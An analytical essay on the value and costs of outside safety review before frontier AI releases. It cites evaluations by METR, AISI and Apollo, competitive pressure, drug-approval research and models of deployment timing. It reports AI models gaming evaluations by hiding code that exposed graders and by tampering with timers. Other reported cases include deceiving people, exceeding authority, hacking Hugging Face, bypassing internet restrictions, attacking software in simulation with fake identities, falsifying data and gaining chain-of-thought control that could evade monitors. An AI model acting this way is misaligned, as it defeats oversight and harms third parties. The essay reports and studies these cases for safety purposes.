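In the recommendation that OpenAI only partly addressed, METR asked for clear criteria for classing a model as High, including which expert baselines it would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" which also considers threats and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had fixed internal thresholds for biological and chemical risk in advance, but it didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. METR's request was much like the check suggested in the last section, a written statement of which findings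 would change the decision. Without one, outsiders who help improve a test can't tell whether its result will affect the decision.

OpenAI ran only two of the six additional evaluations that METR proposed, and did not adopt METR's one suggestion for reducing the risk. OpenAI's instructions to reviewers originally covered such suggestions, but the final version left them out. The review improved the evidence behind an irreversible decision, in less time than most executives would probably expect, but there is no sign that it changed the decision.

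### Reviews that no release depended on

Several of METR's largest reviews came too late to affect the release of the models they covered. METR published its first review of an Anthropic sabotage risk report in October 2025, five months after the model in question, Claude Opus 4, went on sale. Anthropic argued in the report that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by secretly working against the people using it. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but disputed parts of the reasoning. A review of the equivalent report for Claude Opus 4.6 followed in March 2026, about five weeks after that model's release, and three reviews of sections of Anthropic's broader Risk Reports came out in May, October and November. Anthropic can use these reviews to write a better argument for its next model.

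METR found previously unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in a March 2026 review, then carried out a similar exercise at OpenAI. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system, and in October they reported a number of new vulnerabilities. Two reviews are a small sample, but in both, the reviewers found weaknesses when given access to systems that nobody can examine through an ordinary API.

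Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the broadest exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Over four weeks, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies might start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to confidential information about how staff used them. It ran six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure, and collected incidents the companies reported privately.

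According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

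METR published these findings on 19 May. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The report hadn't identified the vulnerabilities the agents used, so it would be unfair to say that OpenAI ignored a specific warning. But OpenAI introduced what it calls strict controls for training and evaluations only after the attack, to address vulnerabilities "that the incident brought to light". The attack seems to have changed the company's internal practices more than METR's report did.

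### Two models tested before release

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API. OpenAI provided the final model, a version without the usual refusals, and the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). METR planned to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time (METR, 2026).

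METR couldn't get a robust measurement of the model's time horizon because the model cheated too much. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, the model hid code in its submissions that exposed the tests METR would use to mark them. On another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) if it left those attempts out.

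METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. This conclusion was less independent than it sounds, because METR relied partly on the general trend in AI capabilities and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also already knew about the cheating. R&D World points out that the company's own system card acknowledged that the model cheated and fabricated research results. OpenAI launched the model to a limited group of partners on 26 June, the day METR published, and nothing suggests that METR's findings were the reason for the limit.

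METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour, since this suggested that the company would notice something worse. But it cautioned that a conventional evaluation before release cannot establish whether models are merely getting better at evading the monitors, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, AISI tested it in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts at the task had failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in some runs, Astra attacked open-source software unrelated to the exercise. It wrote malicious code, invented identities to deceive developers, and made honest contributions first to win their trust. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions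 didn't mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

Other AI models simulated the whole environment, so Astra harmed nobody. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the target isn't real, but AISI didn't know whether that was so. It pointed out that other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them. A careless test can also cause some of the harm it is meant to detect. During what it called a routine cyber evaluation, AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

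AISI also found that Astra would be harder to monitor than its predecessor. Without writing out any reasoning, it could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It followed instructions about what to put in its chain of thought 93% of the time, up from 48%. Both changes could help a model hide what it is doing. AISI didn't test whether Astra actually evades monitors, and it ran out of time for a fuller evaluation in which the model acts as an agent.

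Apollo had even less time, three days, with the chain of thought visible for two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting, Astra's reasoning raised the possibility that it was in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way.

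OpenAI published these findings and released the model. It restricted access to the most advanced cybersecurity features, but by its account this was because of the model's cyber capabilities, which it had itself rated "Critical".

| Review | Time and access | Main finding | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo on Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Early snapshot | Frequent scheming; advised against deployment | Changed: Anthropic released a later version, but says it already knew |
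| UK and US institutes on OpenAI and Anthropic safeguards, 2025 | Months of repeated testing | Security holes and jailbreaks | Left as it was; the labs fixed the flaws |
| METR on gpt-oss, 2025 | Documents and a meeting; changes had to fit into 14 business days | 17 ways to improve the tests | Left as it was; OpenAI improved the tests |
| METR on Anthropic's sabotage and risk reports, 2025–26 | Written safety arguments | Agreed with the first report's conclusion, disputed some of its reasoning | Left as it was; the first two reviews came after release |
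| METR on monitoring at Anthropic and, with Redwood, at OpenAI, 2026 | Three weeks each, with internal access | Previously unknown weaknesses | No release at stake |
| METR on four companies, 2026 | Four weeks; internal models and confidential information | Agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment | No release at stake |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | API, with raw chain of thought | Too much cheating to measure the time horizon | Left as it was |
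| AISI on GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Limited time before release | Unauthorised attacks in simulation; harder to monitor | Left as it was; OpenAI's own cyber assessment led to limits on access |

### Which reviews become public

These cases are a poor sample of all outside reviews. A lab usually shares confidential information with a reviewer under a private contract, and Brundage and colleagues note that the lab can substantially influence the review's timing, its scope and what the reviewer publishes. For example, OpenAI had the right to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol. A lab that expects a bad result can decline the review, or agree only to questions it is comfortable with.

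METR's published work depends heavily on developers' cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports on particular models, and the developer was involved in 12. For the other three, METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen after their release. None of the 15 is about a Google model. Almost everything METR has published about unreleased models therefore concerns models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which chose to give it access.

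It's unclear which way this distorts the picture. Companies like to publicise flaws they have already fixed, which makes reviews look more effective than they are. But if an outsider's private objection persuaded a lab to abandon a model, there would be no launch or system card, and the public might never hear about it. So the absence of a known veto is weaker evidence than it first appears, though it still suggests that vetoes are uncommon, since labs would have some reason to publicise one.

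### Would the labs have found the flaws anyway?

In at least three cases, the lab said it had seen much the same problem. Anthropic had noticed the behaviour that alarmed Apollo, and OpenAI had noticed GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. OpenAI's own tests of Astra also showed a sharp rise in the model's control over its chain of thought, and its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed on launch day that the model had become harder to monitor. In these cases, AISI, METR and Apollo helped by giving the public a reason to believe the labs, but they told executives little that would have changed their minds.

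OpenAI's staff sometimes found more than the outsiders did. Four private organisations tried to jailbreak Astra before release, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated attacks found new jailbreaks that helped with writing exploits, and the company added defences. OpenAI's attackers could read the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, and part of the search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. Astra defeated no fully hardened targets in tests by the security company Irregular, but OpenAI's experts watched it break into the official release of a browser after 41 hours of work. An executive who relied only on Irregular's tests might have underestimated the model.

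AISI's simulated attacks gave a less reassuring result than OpenAI's own test. OpenAI used a decoy server to test whether Astra would attack systems outside the scope of an exercise, and found that it seldom did so unless instructed. The company told the public that Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. AISI used a different scenario and saw unauthorised attacks in 12% of runs. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, AISI reported that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. This is probably the best published example of outsiders contradicting a lab's reassuring result before a release, although its strength depends on how Astra interpreted the simulation.

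The two monitoring reviews are also good evidence that outsiders find things labs miss, since the weaknesses they found were new. Together, the cases suggest that outsiders find few additional problems when they run familiar tests with less access than the staff have, and considerably more when they try a new scenario or work inside the company. However, a lab usually says it "already knew" about a problem after the outsiders have reported it, and nobody outside can check that claim.

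### Finding, fixing and stopping

Outside reviews have stopped almost no releases, but they can be useful without doing so. Under the formula in the last section, a review gets credit for any serious flaw that the lab finds and fixes in time, and most fixes don't require cancelling a launch. If OpenAI can close a dangerous hole in one business day, a review that reveals it may be worth a great deal and barely delay the release.

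Finding a flaw can also be uninformative. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so an executive who hears that testers have jailbroken a new model learns almost nothing about whether to release it. It is more useful to know how hard the jailbreak was. For some kinds of malicious request, AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart. A lab could reasonably release the model that was harder to break and hold back the other.

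A lab can't quickly fix a model's ability to control its chain of thought, and it may not know what caused it. OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it released Astra. It argued that it could confidently deploy the model despite the loss of monitorability because Astra was more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions. That confidence rested largely on tests of behaviour. Apollo had just said that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests weren't substantial evidence, because the model so often knew it might be in a test, and OpenAI's simulations had the same weakness to a lesser degree. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned. In the public record so far, labs that found a problem of this kind in a finished model have disclosed it and released the model. OpenAI also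 went ahead with an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users after some of its own testers had expressed doubts.

### How a lab could measure the added detection rate

A lab could roughly estimate this rate from reviews it already commissions. Before the outside reviewers start, staff would give someone neutral a list of every serious flaw they know about. The reviewers would not see the list while they work.

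Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff list has 20 flaws and the outsiders find 10, 8 of them on the list. The outsiders have then found 40% of the flaws the staff knew about. If they are equally good at finding flaws the staff missed, the two new ones are about 40% of those, so the staff probably missed about five, and about three remain to be found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and counting how many of the marked ones turn up in a second catch.

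The estimate will be too high if both groups look in the same places. Outsiders who use the lab's methods will rediscover most of the known flaws and still miss the ones those methods can't reveal. A lab could check for this by planting different kinds of flaws and counting how many the reviewers catch. AISI used a related exercise, called an auditing game, to compare ten ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform. In an auditing game, one team prepares models with a hidden fault and another tries to detect it. Planting flaws in a frontier model takes extra work, but writing the list takes almost none, and the list would also show whether staff had known about a flaw before the outsiders reported it.

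## What does waiting cost, and what do rivals do meanwhile?

Even a review that finds a serious flaw delays a model that people would use and pay for. The earlier worked example used a cost of $10m or $50m a week, but neither figure came from a real lab. To get a better estimate, an executive has to add up the effects of later revenue, a shorter lead over rivals, staff time, the risk of leaks, and what users lose by going without the model.

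### The parts of the cost

Revenue is the part most likely to mislead. In *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), Reuters reported, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's sales at the end of July were running at more than $65bn a year, or about $1.25bn a week. An executive who took that weekly figure as the cost of a week's delay would conclude that the review in the worked example, worth $38.05m, could justify a delay of only five hours.

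But a lab that holds back a new model still sells its old ones, so the delay defers only the extra revenue the new model would bring in. The lab also doesn't pay to serve the new model while it waits. The table shows how much this matters under two invented assumptions, that the new model would raise sales by 10% and that half of the extra revenue would be profit.

| What the lab counts | Cost per week | Delay that a $38.05m review justifies |
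|---|---|---|
| All its revenue | $1.25bn | 5 hours |
| Revenue that the new model adds | $125m | 2.1 days |
| Profit on that added revenue | $62.5m | 4.3 days |

Even the last row is only a starting point, because the lab loses less if customers wait for the model and more if they sign long contracts with a rival.

The second part is the lost lead time over those rivals, which is why executives count in weeks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found that a lead in capabilities lasted a median of about seven weeks. If rivals keep to their own schedules, a three-week review uses up three of those seven weeks, and after a ten-week review the lab launches a model that a rival has already overtaken. The value of the lost weeks is harder to estimate. When leads are short, each week in front is scarcer, but losing the lead is also less serious because the lab may regain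 it with its next model. A lead would be worth far more if it helped the lab stay ahead, for instance because the best model sped up the lab's own research. But the lab can still get that benefit by using the model internally during a review that delays only the release.

Staff time is easier to overlook. An outside review takes staff away from other work, because outsiders need documents, working access and someone to answer questions. Anthropic's internal work on safeguards had the same effect. In the month before it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards by moving people from other teams.

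The risk of a leak depends more on how many people have access, and to what, than on how many weeks they have it. A leaked benchmark score or launch date will be stale within weeks, but a stolen training method could help a rival for much longer, and a lab can never recover stolen weights.

Finally, a delay deprives users only of what the new model would do for them beyond what they can already get. Some of that benefit may be protection. Claude Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to trusted partners who would use it to find and repair weaknesses in software. Each week that such a model is delayed leaves some of those weaknesses open, but also keeps the same abilities away from attackers.

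### How competition shortens review

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The newspaper had spoken to eight people, some of them OpenAI employees and others outside testers (Jikguard, *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months*, 2025). GPT-4, released in 2023, had gone through six months of tests, and some of its dangerous capabilities came to light only two months in (Windows Central, citing the same report). The newspaper's sources thought OpenAI was hurrying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*).

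The complaints were also about which models OpenAI tested. The company had promised to test whether someone could adapt its models for misuse, such as making biological weapons, but had reportedly run these tests only on older and weaker models. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test early snapshots of a model, known as checkpoints, and then release a different version.

OpenAI disputed the conclusion more than the facts. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, partly by automating many tests. The company said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the newly updated Preparedness Framework.

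Automation is a fair defense of shorter testing when the tests put fixed questions to a model, since a computer can run those overnight. It's a weaker defense when the tests might lead to discoveries like the one testers made two months into their work on GPT-4. Still, the accusation comes from unnamed people, some of whom may have been unhappy with their employer, and nobody has published a measurement of what the shorter tests missed.

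METR's access to o3, which OpenAI released later that April, is better documented, but accounts of its length differ. OpenAI's system card puts it at 15 days, while The Decoder gives three weeks. METR examined earlier checkpoints and used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. It called the time "relatively short" and thought more effort would have got better performance from the model, according to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, which summarises a TechCrunch article. OpenAI denied compromising on safety. For GPT-4.5, released a couple of months before o3, METR had received an earlier checkpoint only a week before launch.

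In those 15 days, METR caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of its attempts. On one task, the model was asked to make a computation run faster, and it tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by rewriting the timing functions.

A hurried review can catch behaviour as common as that, but it is much worse at catching rare behaviour. To have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens in 1% of attempts, a tester needs about 300 attempts, and for something that happens once in 10,000, about 30,000. More computers can make up for lost weeks if the attempts are automated, but not if a person has to think of each new attack. Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra in 2026 suggest that outside testers' access has not become reliably longer since.

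### A simulated race

The Financial Times's sources inferred the motive for OpenAI's haste. An experiment shows more directly how people behave when a rival might get ahead, although the participants were not executives. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online. Each played a company racing one other player to develop a technology. In each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so games averaged nine rounds.

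The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and players who tied for the lead split them. But any winner, including one who tied, might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything.

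If two players both choose Safe in all nine rounds, each collects 9 points from the rounds and half the prize, 59 in all. If both always choose Unsafe, each collects 18 points and half the prize but may then lose it all, so the average is about 61 points when the maximum risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. In the two riskier groups, a pair that always chooses Unsafe therefore does far worse than a pair that always chooses Safe. Yet either player in a pair that always chooses Safe could win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe once.

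The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People in the 90% group did not choose Unsafe less often than people in the 60% group, and a separate test of risk appetite did not predict people's choices. (The researchers added the 10% group later.) The findings about rivalry come from analyses they devised after seeing these results.

The strongest predictor in those analyses was the opponent's previous move. When a participant was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

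The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead went with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe, so players who were behind took more risks. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). It also seems to have depended on the player's own last move. Added together, the published coefficients imply that players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again when ahead.

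Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much risk the same people would have taken without one. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a flawed AI model may hurt the public, so the experiment probably understates the risk real companies would take. On the other hand, real companies face regulators, lawsuits and reporters, which the players didn't. The study provides reasonably good evidence that people copy a rival's carelessness. They seem to copy care as well, since participants were more likely to switch to Safe after the opponent had chosen it. A lab that visibly waits for a review may therefore make it a little easier for its rivals to wait too.

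If every leading lab spent the same three weeks on outside review, none would lose its lead to another, which would remove much of the downside of delay. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes AI executives and researchers who want governments, rivals or other institutions to impose this kind of restraint, because they don't think one company can safely slow down alone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, responded to such calls by saying that America can't pause because China won't.

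There is also some reason to doubt how much the companies want a common rule. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for compulsory outside audits. If a rule bound every lab, none could use competition as an excuse for skipping review, so a company that opposes such a rule is presumably worried about more than its rivals.

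### Going ahead and then having to stop

Skipping or shortening a review doesn't guarantee that a model stays on sale, so a lab has to weigh the cost of a delay against the cost of a forced withdrawal. The clearest case so far is Anthropic's Fable 5, which complicates both sides' arguments because the company had not skipped review. In the weeks before the launch on 9 June 2026, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to the company. None of them found a universal jailbreak.

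Three days after the launch, Anthropic received an order under US export controls to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. On 26 June, the government allowed some American organisations to regain access to Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after about 19 days offline. Meanwhile, OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group of partners. There is no public figure for how many customers changed supplier.

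The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models on the same work, and several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

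Anthropic sees the case as a government recalling a product over a minor flaw. It designed its safeguards to block many harmless requests as a margin of safety, and it says the Amazon technique got only as far as that margin. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, written on the day of the order, Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

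The government's view is harder to give fairly, because almost everything public about it comes from Anthropic. The order cited national security but, according to Anthropic, did not explain the specific concern. Officials evidently thought that a known way past the safeguards of a model so capable at hacking was enough to justify cutting off foreign users first and settling the details later. They could also point out that Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. However, while one part of the government had taken the model off the market, Anthropic says that another part, the testing centre CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

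Amazon found something that the reviewers had missed, or had seen and thought unimportant, but that doesn't make outside review useless. The reviewers found no universal jailbreak, and as far as anyone knows, that result was correct. Before the launch, nobody had settled how bad a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. Another thousand hours of red-teaming would not have answered that, but a conversation with officials might have. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it needs, and how easily someone could discover it. The company has also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

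An executive can use the case to roughly estimate how much a review would have to reduce the risk of being stopped. The stoppage lasted nineteen days, or 2.7 weeks. If a week offline did no more harm than a week of planned delay, a one-week review would be justified on this ground alone only if it cut the chance of such a stoppage by 37 percentage points, which is a lot to expect. But a week offline is probably more harmful, because customers have already built the model into their work and get no warning. If it were three times as harmful, the review would need to cut the chance by only 12 points.

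OpenAI imposed its pauses that same summer on itself. Fortune (2026) reports that the company paused some training of its latest models after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and that it tightened internal security because of early evidence of Astra's hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause covered two weeks of the reinforcement learning, or training by reward, that prepares models for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. In late September OpenAI paused training again after an agent got round a restriction on internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

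OpenAI's customers kept the models they already had during these pauses, and the company could choose what to stop and when to restart. But the pauses may have delayed more work than a review before release would, because a review holds up one model, while a week without training can push back every later model. OpenAI nevertheless began rolling out Astra six days after the large run restarted, so a leading lab can evidently stop important work for weeks and remain competitive. Both pauses came after something had gone wrong. The July attack had already harmed another company, and an estimate of OpenAI's own losses from the pause would leave out that harm.

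### What faster drug approval gained and lost

Nobody has yet measured, across many AI models, whether faster review lets more flaws through, but researchers have measured this for medicines. In 1992 the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new drugs, to charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions.

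Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals then bunched together just before the deadlines. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems, including market withdrawals and new warnings of severe side effects, than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and a correction followed, so the size of the effect in the original paper is not reliable. The direction has held up better, since Carpenter and colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). This may be partly because reviewers leave the hardest cases until last.

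Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* that the faster approvals brought benefits equivalent to as many as 310,000 years of life, because patients got useful drugs sooner. Even on extreme assumptions, they put the harm from drugs that later proved unsafe at no more than about 56,000 years. They calculated the first figure by estimating the dollar value of the earlier sales to patients and companies and converting it into years of life, not by counting patients who lived longer, so the figure depends on the conversion rate they chose.

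The two results are compatible because faster review can do good overall even if rushed decisions are worse than the rest. The 1992 law saved time both by paying for more reviewers and by setting deadlines, but a lab could do one without the other. More reviewers shorten the wait without anyone having to stop early, while a deadline may shorten it by making people approve what they would otherwise have looked at again. An executive who worries about delay should therefore pay for more outside testers before setting a deadline for the existing ones.

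The comparison with drug approval favours speed more than it should for AI. By the time a drug reaches the FDA, its maker has usually spent years testing it on people, and the agency mostly examines the results. An outside evaluator of an AI model often has to do the testing as well. A bad drug also harms patients one at a time, and doctors can stop prescribing it, so economists can put an upper limit on the damage, but there is no such limit for the worst outcomes that critics of AI have in mind.

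### When delay itself costs lives

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies the same kind of reasoning to when humanity should launch AI far more capable than people. Such AI might kill everyone, but it might also cure disease and ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, so a delay would also include deaths that the AI might have prevented. Bostrom compares building it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of their illness, rather than to Russian roulette, as others have.

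His simplest model compares launching at once with never launching. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, the remaining risks of death would allow an average of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result owes nearly everything to the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

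Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk over time. In his model, it is usually best to launch straight away when the risk starts low. When the risk starts higher, it is best to wait, typically for less than ten years. The best waiting time is longest when safety research progresses fairly slowly. If progress is fast, the risk soon falls far enough to launch. If it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk little, and people die in the meantime.

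This still leaves room for outside review. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Outside critics could examine the finished system during that pause. He warns, though, that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

A lab also can't use the daily death toll to estimate the harm of delaying an ordinary release. On Bostrom's reasoning, delaying superintelligence by a week would lead to up to 1.2 million deaths. But delaying one company's next model by a week is unlikely to delay superintelligence by a week, and may not delay it at all while rivals carry on. Attributing all those deaths to the delayed release would repeat, on a much larger scale, the mistake of counting all of a company's revenue.

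Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. If future lives also count, extinction is a far greater loss, and even a small reduction in risk could justify a long delay.

Another objection is that people haven't consented to a risk just because taking it would benefit them on average. Bostrom's patient gets to decide whether to have the operation. Häggström, writing the year before Bostrom, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers, but Häggström points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives a release might put at risk.

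The objection matters most when people would answer differently. Suppose again that a successful launch would add 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with five years left would gain on average at any risk below 80%, but someone with 60 years left would gain only below 25%. At a risk of 50%, the first person would gain on average while the second would lose, and neither could opt out of the other's choice.

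A defender of Bostrom could answer, with some force, that dying people haven't consented to a delay either. But most people think it worse to expose someone to a new danger than to be slow in bringing them a cure. The democratic consent that Häggström asks for would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Consulting outside critics doesn't meet this demand, because the few experts who tell a lab how large the risk is can't accept it on everyone else's behalf.

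## Is more learned by asking first or by releasing gradually?

Delaying a release to consult critics makes sense only if the lab learns something in the meantime, and nobody can study some harms in advance. Reviewers can't observe what happens when millions of people rely on a chatbot for personal advice until millions of people have it. Executives would learn almost nothing about a harm like that from a three-week review, and during those weeks people would go without whatever good the model would have done. This is the best argument against asking first, and OpenAI has built its release policy on it.

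### Learning from the current system

OpenAI releases successive models to the public to learn from real use, a policy it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* argues that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because the company can't predict all the ways people will use or abuse its technology. The company therefore releases new systems to "a steadily broadening group of people" and improves them as it goes.

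OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* ties gradual release to a view of AI development it calls the continuous world, in which each system is a modest step beyond the last. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to "learn from the current system", and releasing models as they improve should also "give society time to adapt to changes". If AI were instead going to become dangerous in one sudden jump, a lab would have to treat today's systems with more caution than they seem to need.

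Gradual release goes back to GPT-2, a text-generating model from 2019. OpenAI at first withheld it for fear of malicious use, then released larger and larger versions over several months and watched how people reacted. MindStudio's *What Is Iterative Deployment?*, an article on a software company's blog, treats this as an early case of iterative deployment. OpenAI now cites GPT-2 as an example of the opposite approach, the extra caution suited to a world where AI advances in sudden jumps. MindStudio's description fits the staged release, while OpenAI's fits the initial decision to withhold the model.

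The argument depends on lessons from one model applying to the next. GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, so what OpenAI had learned by monitoring the earlier model may not have applied well to Astra. OpenAI also earns money by releasing models, so it has a motive to find the argument convincing. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and at least one economist has reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning.

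### If time reveals the harm

He was replying to two other economists, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), who had argued for going slowly. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* describes an economy in which every sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become.

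Each year without a disaster is a little evidence that none is coming. If μ₀ is the chance of a disaster at the start, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if there is going to be one, the chance after t quiet years is

μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀)

Acemoglu and Lensman set μ₀, the initial chance that a disaster is coming, at 20% and assume that it would take 20 years to arrive on average. The chance that one is still to come then drops to 8.4% after 20 years without a disaster and 3.3% after 40. A sector should switch to the technology once the extra output it would gain exceeds its expected loss. That loss is the current chance of a disaster striking, multiplied by the chance of being stuck with the technology (50% in their example) and by what a stuck sector would lose.

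In their more modest scenario, the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one. With these numbers, their formula implies that no sector should switch for about 18 years, and that about 3% should have switched by year 20, 29% by year 30 and 77% by year 40. If the new technology grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years instead of about 40. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because the possible damage grows with the technology, and when the long-run benefits are so large, a short delay takes away only a small share of them.

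The whole case for waiting depends on how people learn. In the equation above, learning doesn't depend on how many sectors have switched to the technology, so society would learn just as quickly if nobody used it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also acknowledge that people might learn something from early adoption, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

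### If only use reveals it

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) changes that assumption. He compares learning without adoption, which he calls "lab learning", with learning by doing, where the chance of discovering a harm rises with the number of people using the technology. In his two-period model, society chooses how widely to adopt AI, sees whether any harm appears, and then chooses again.

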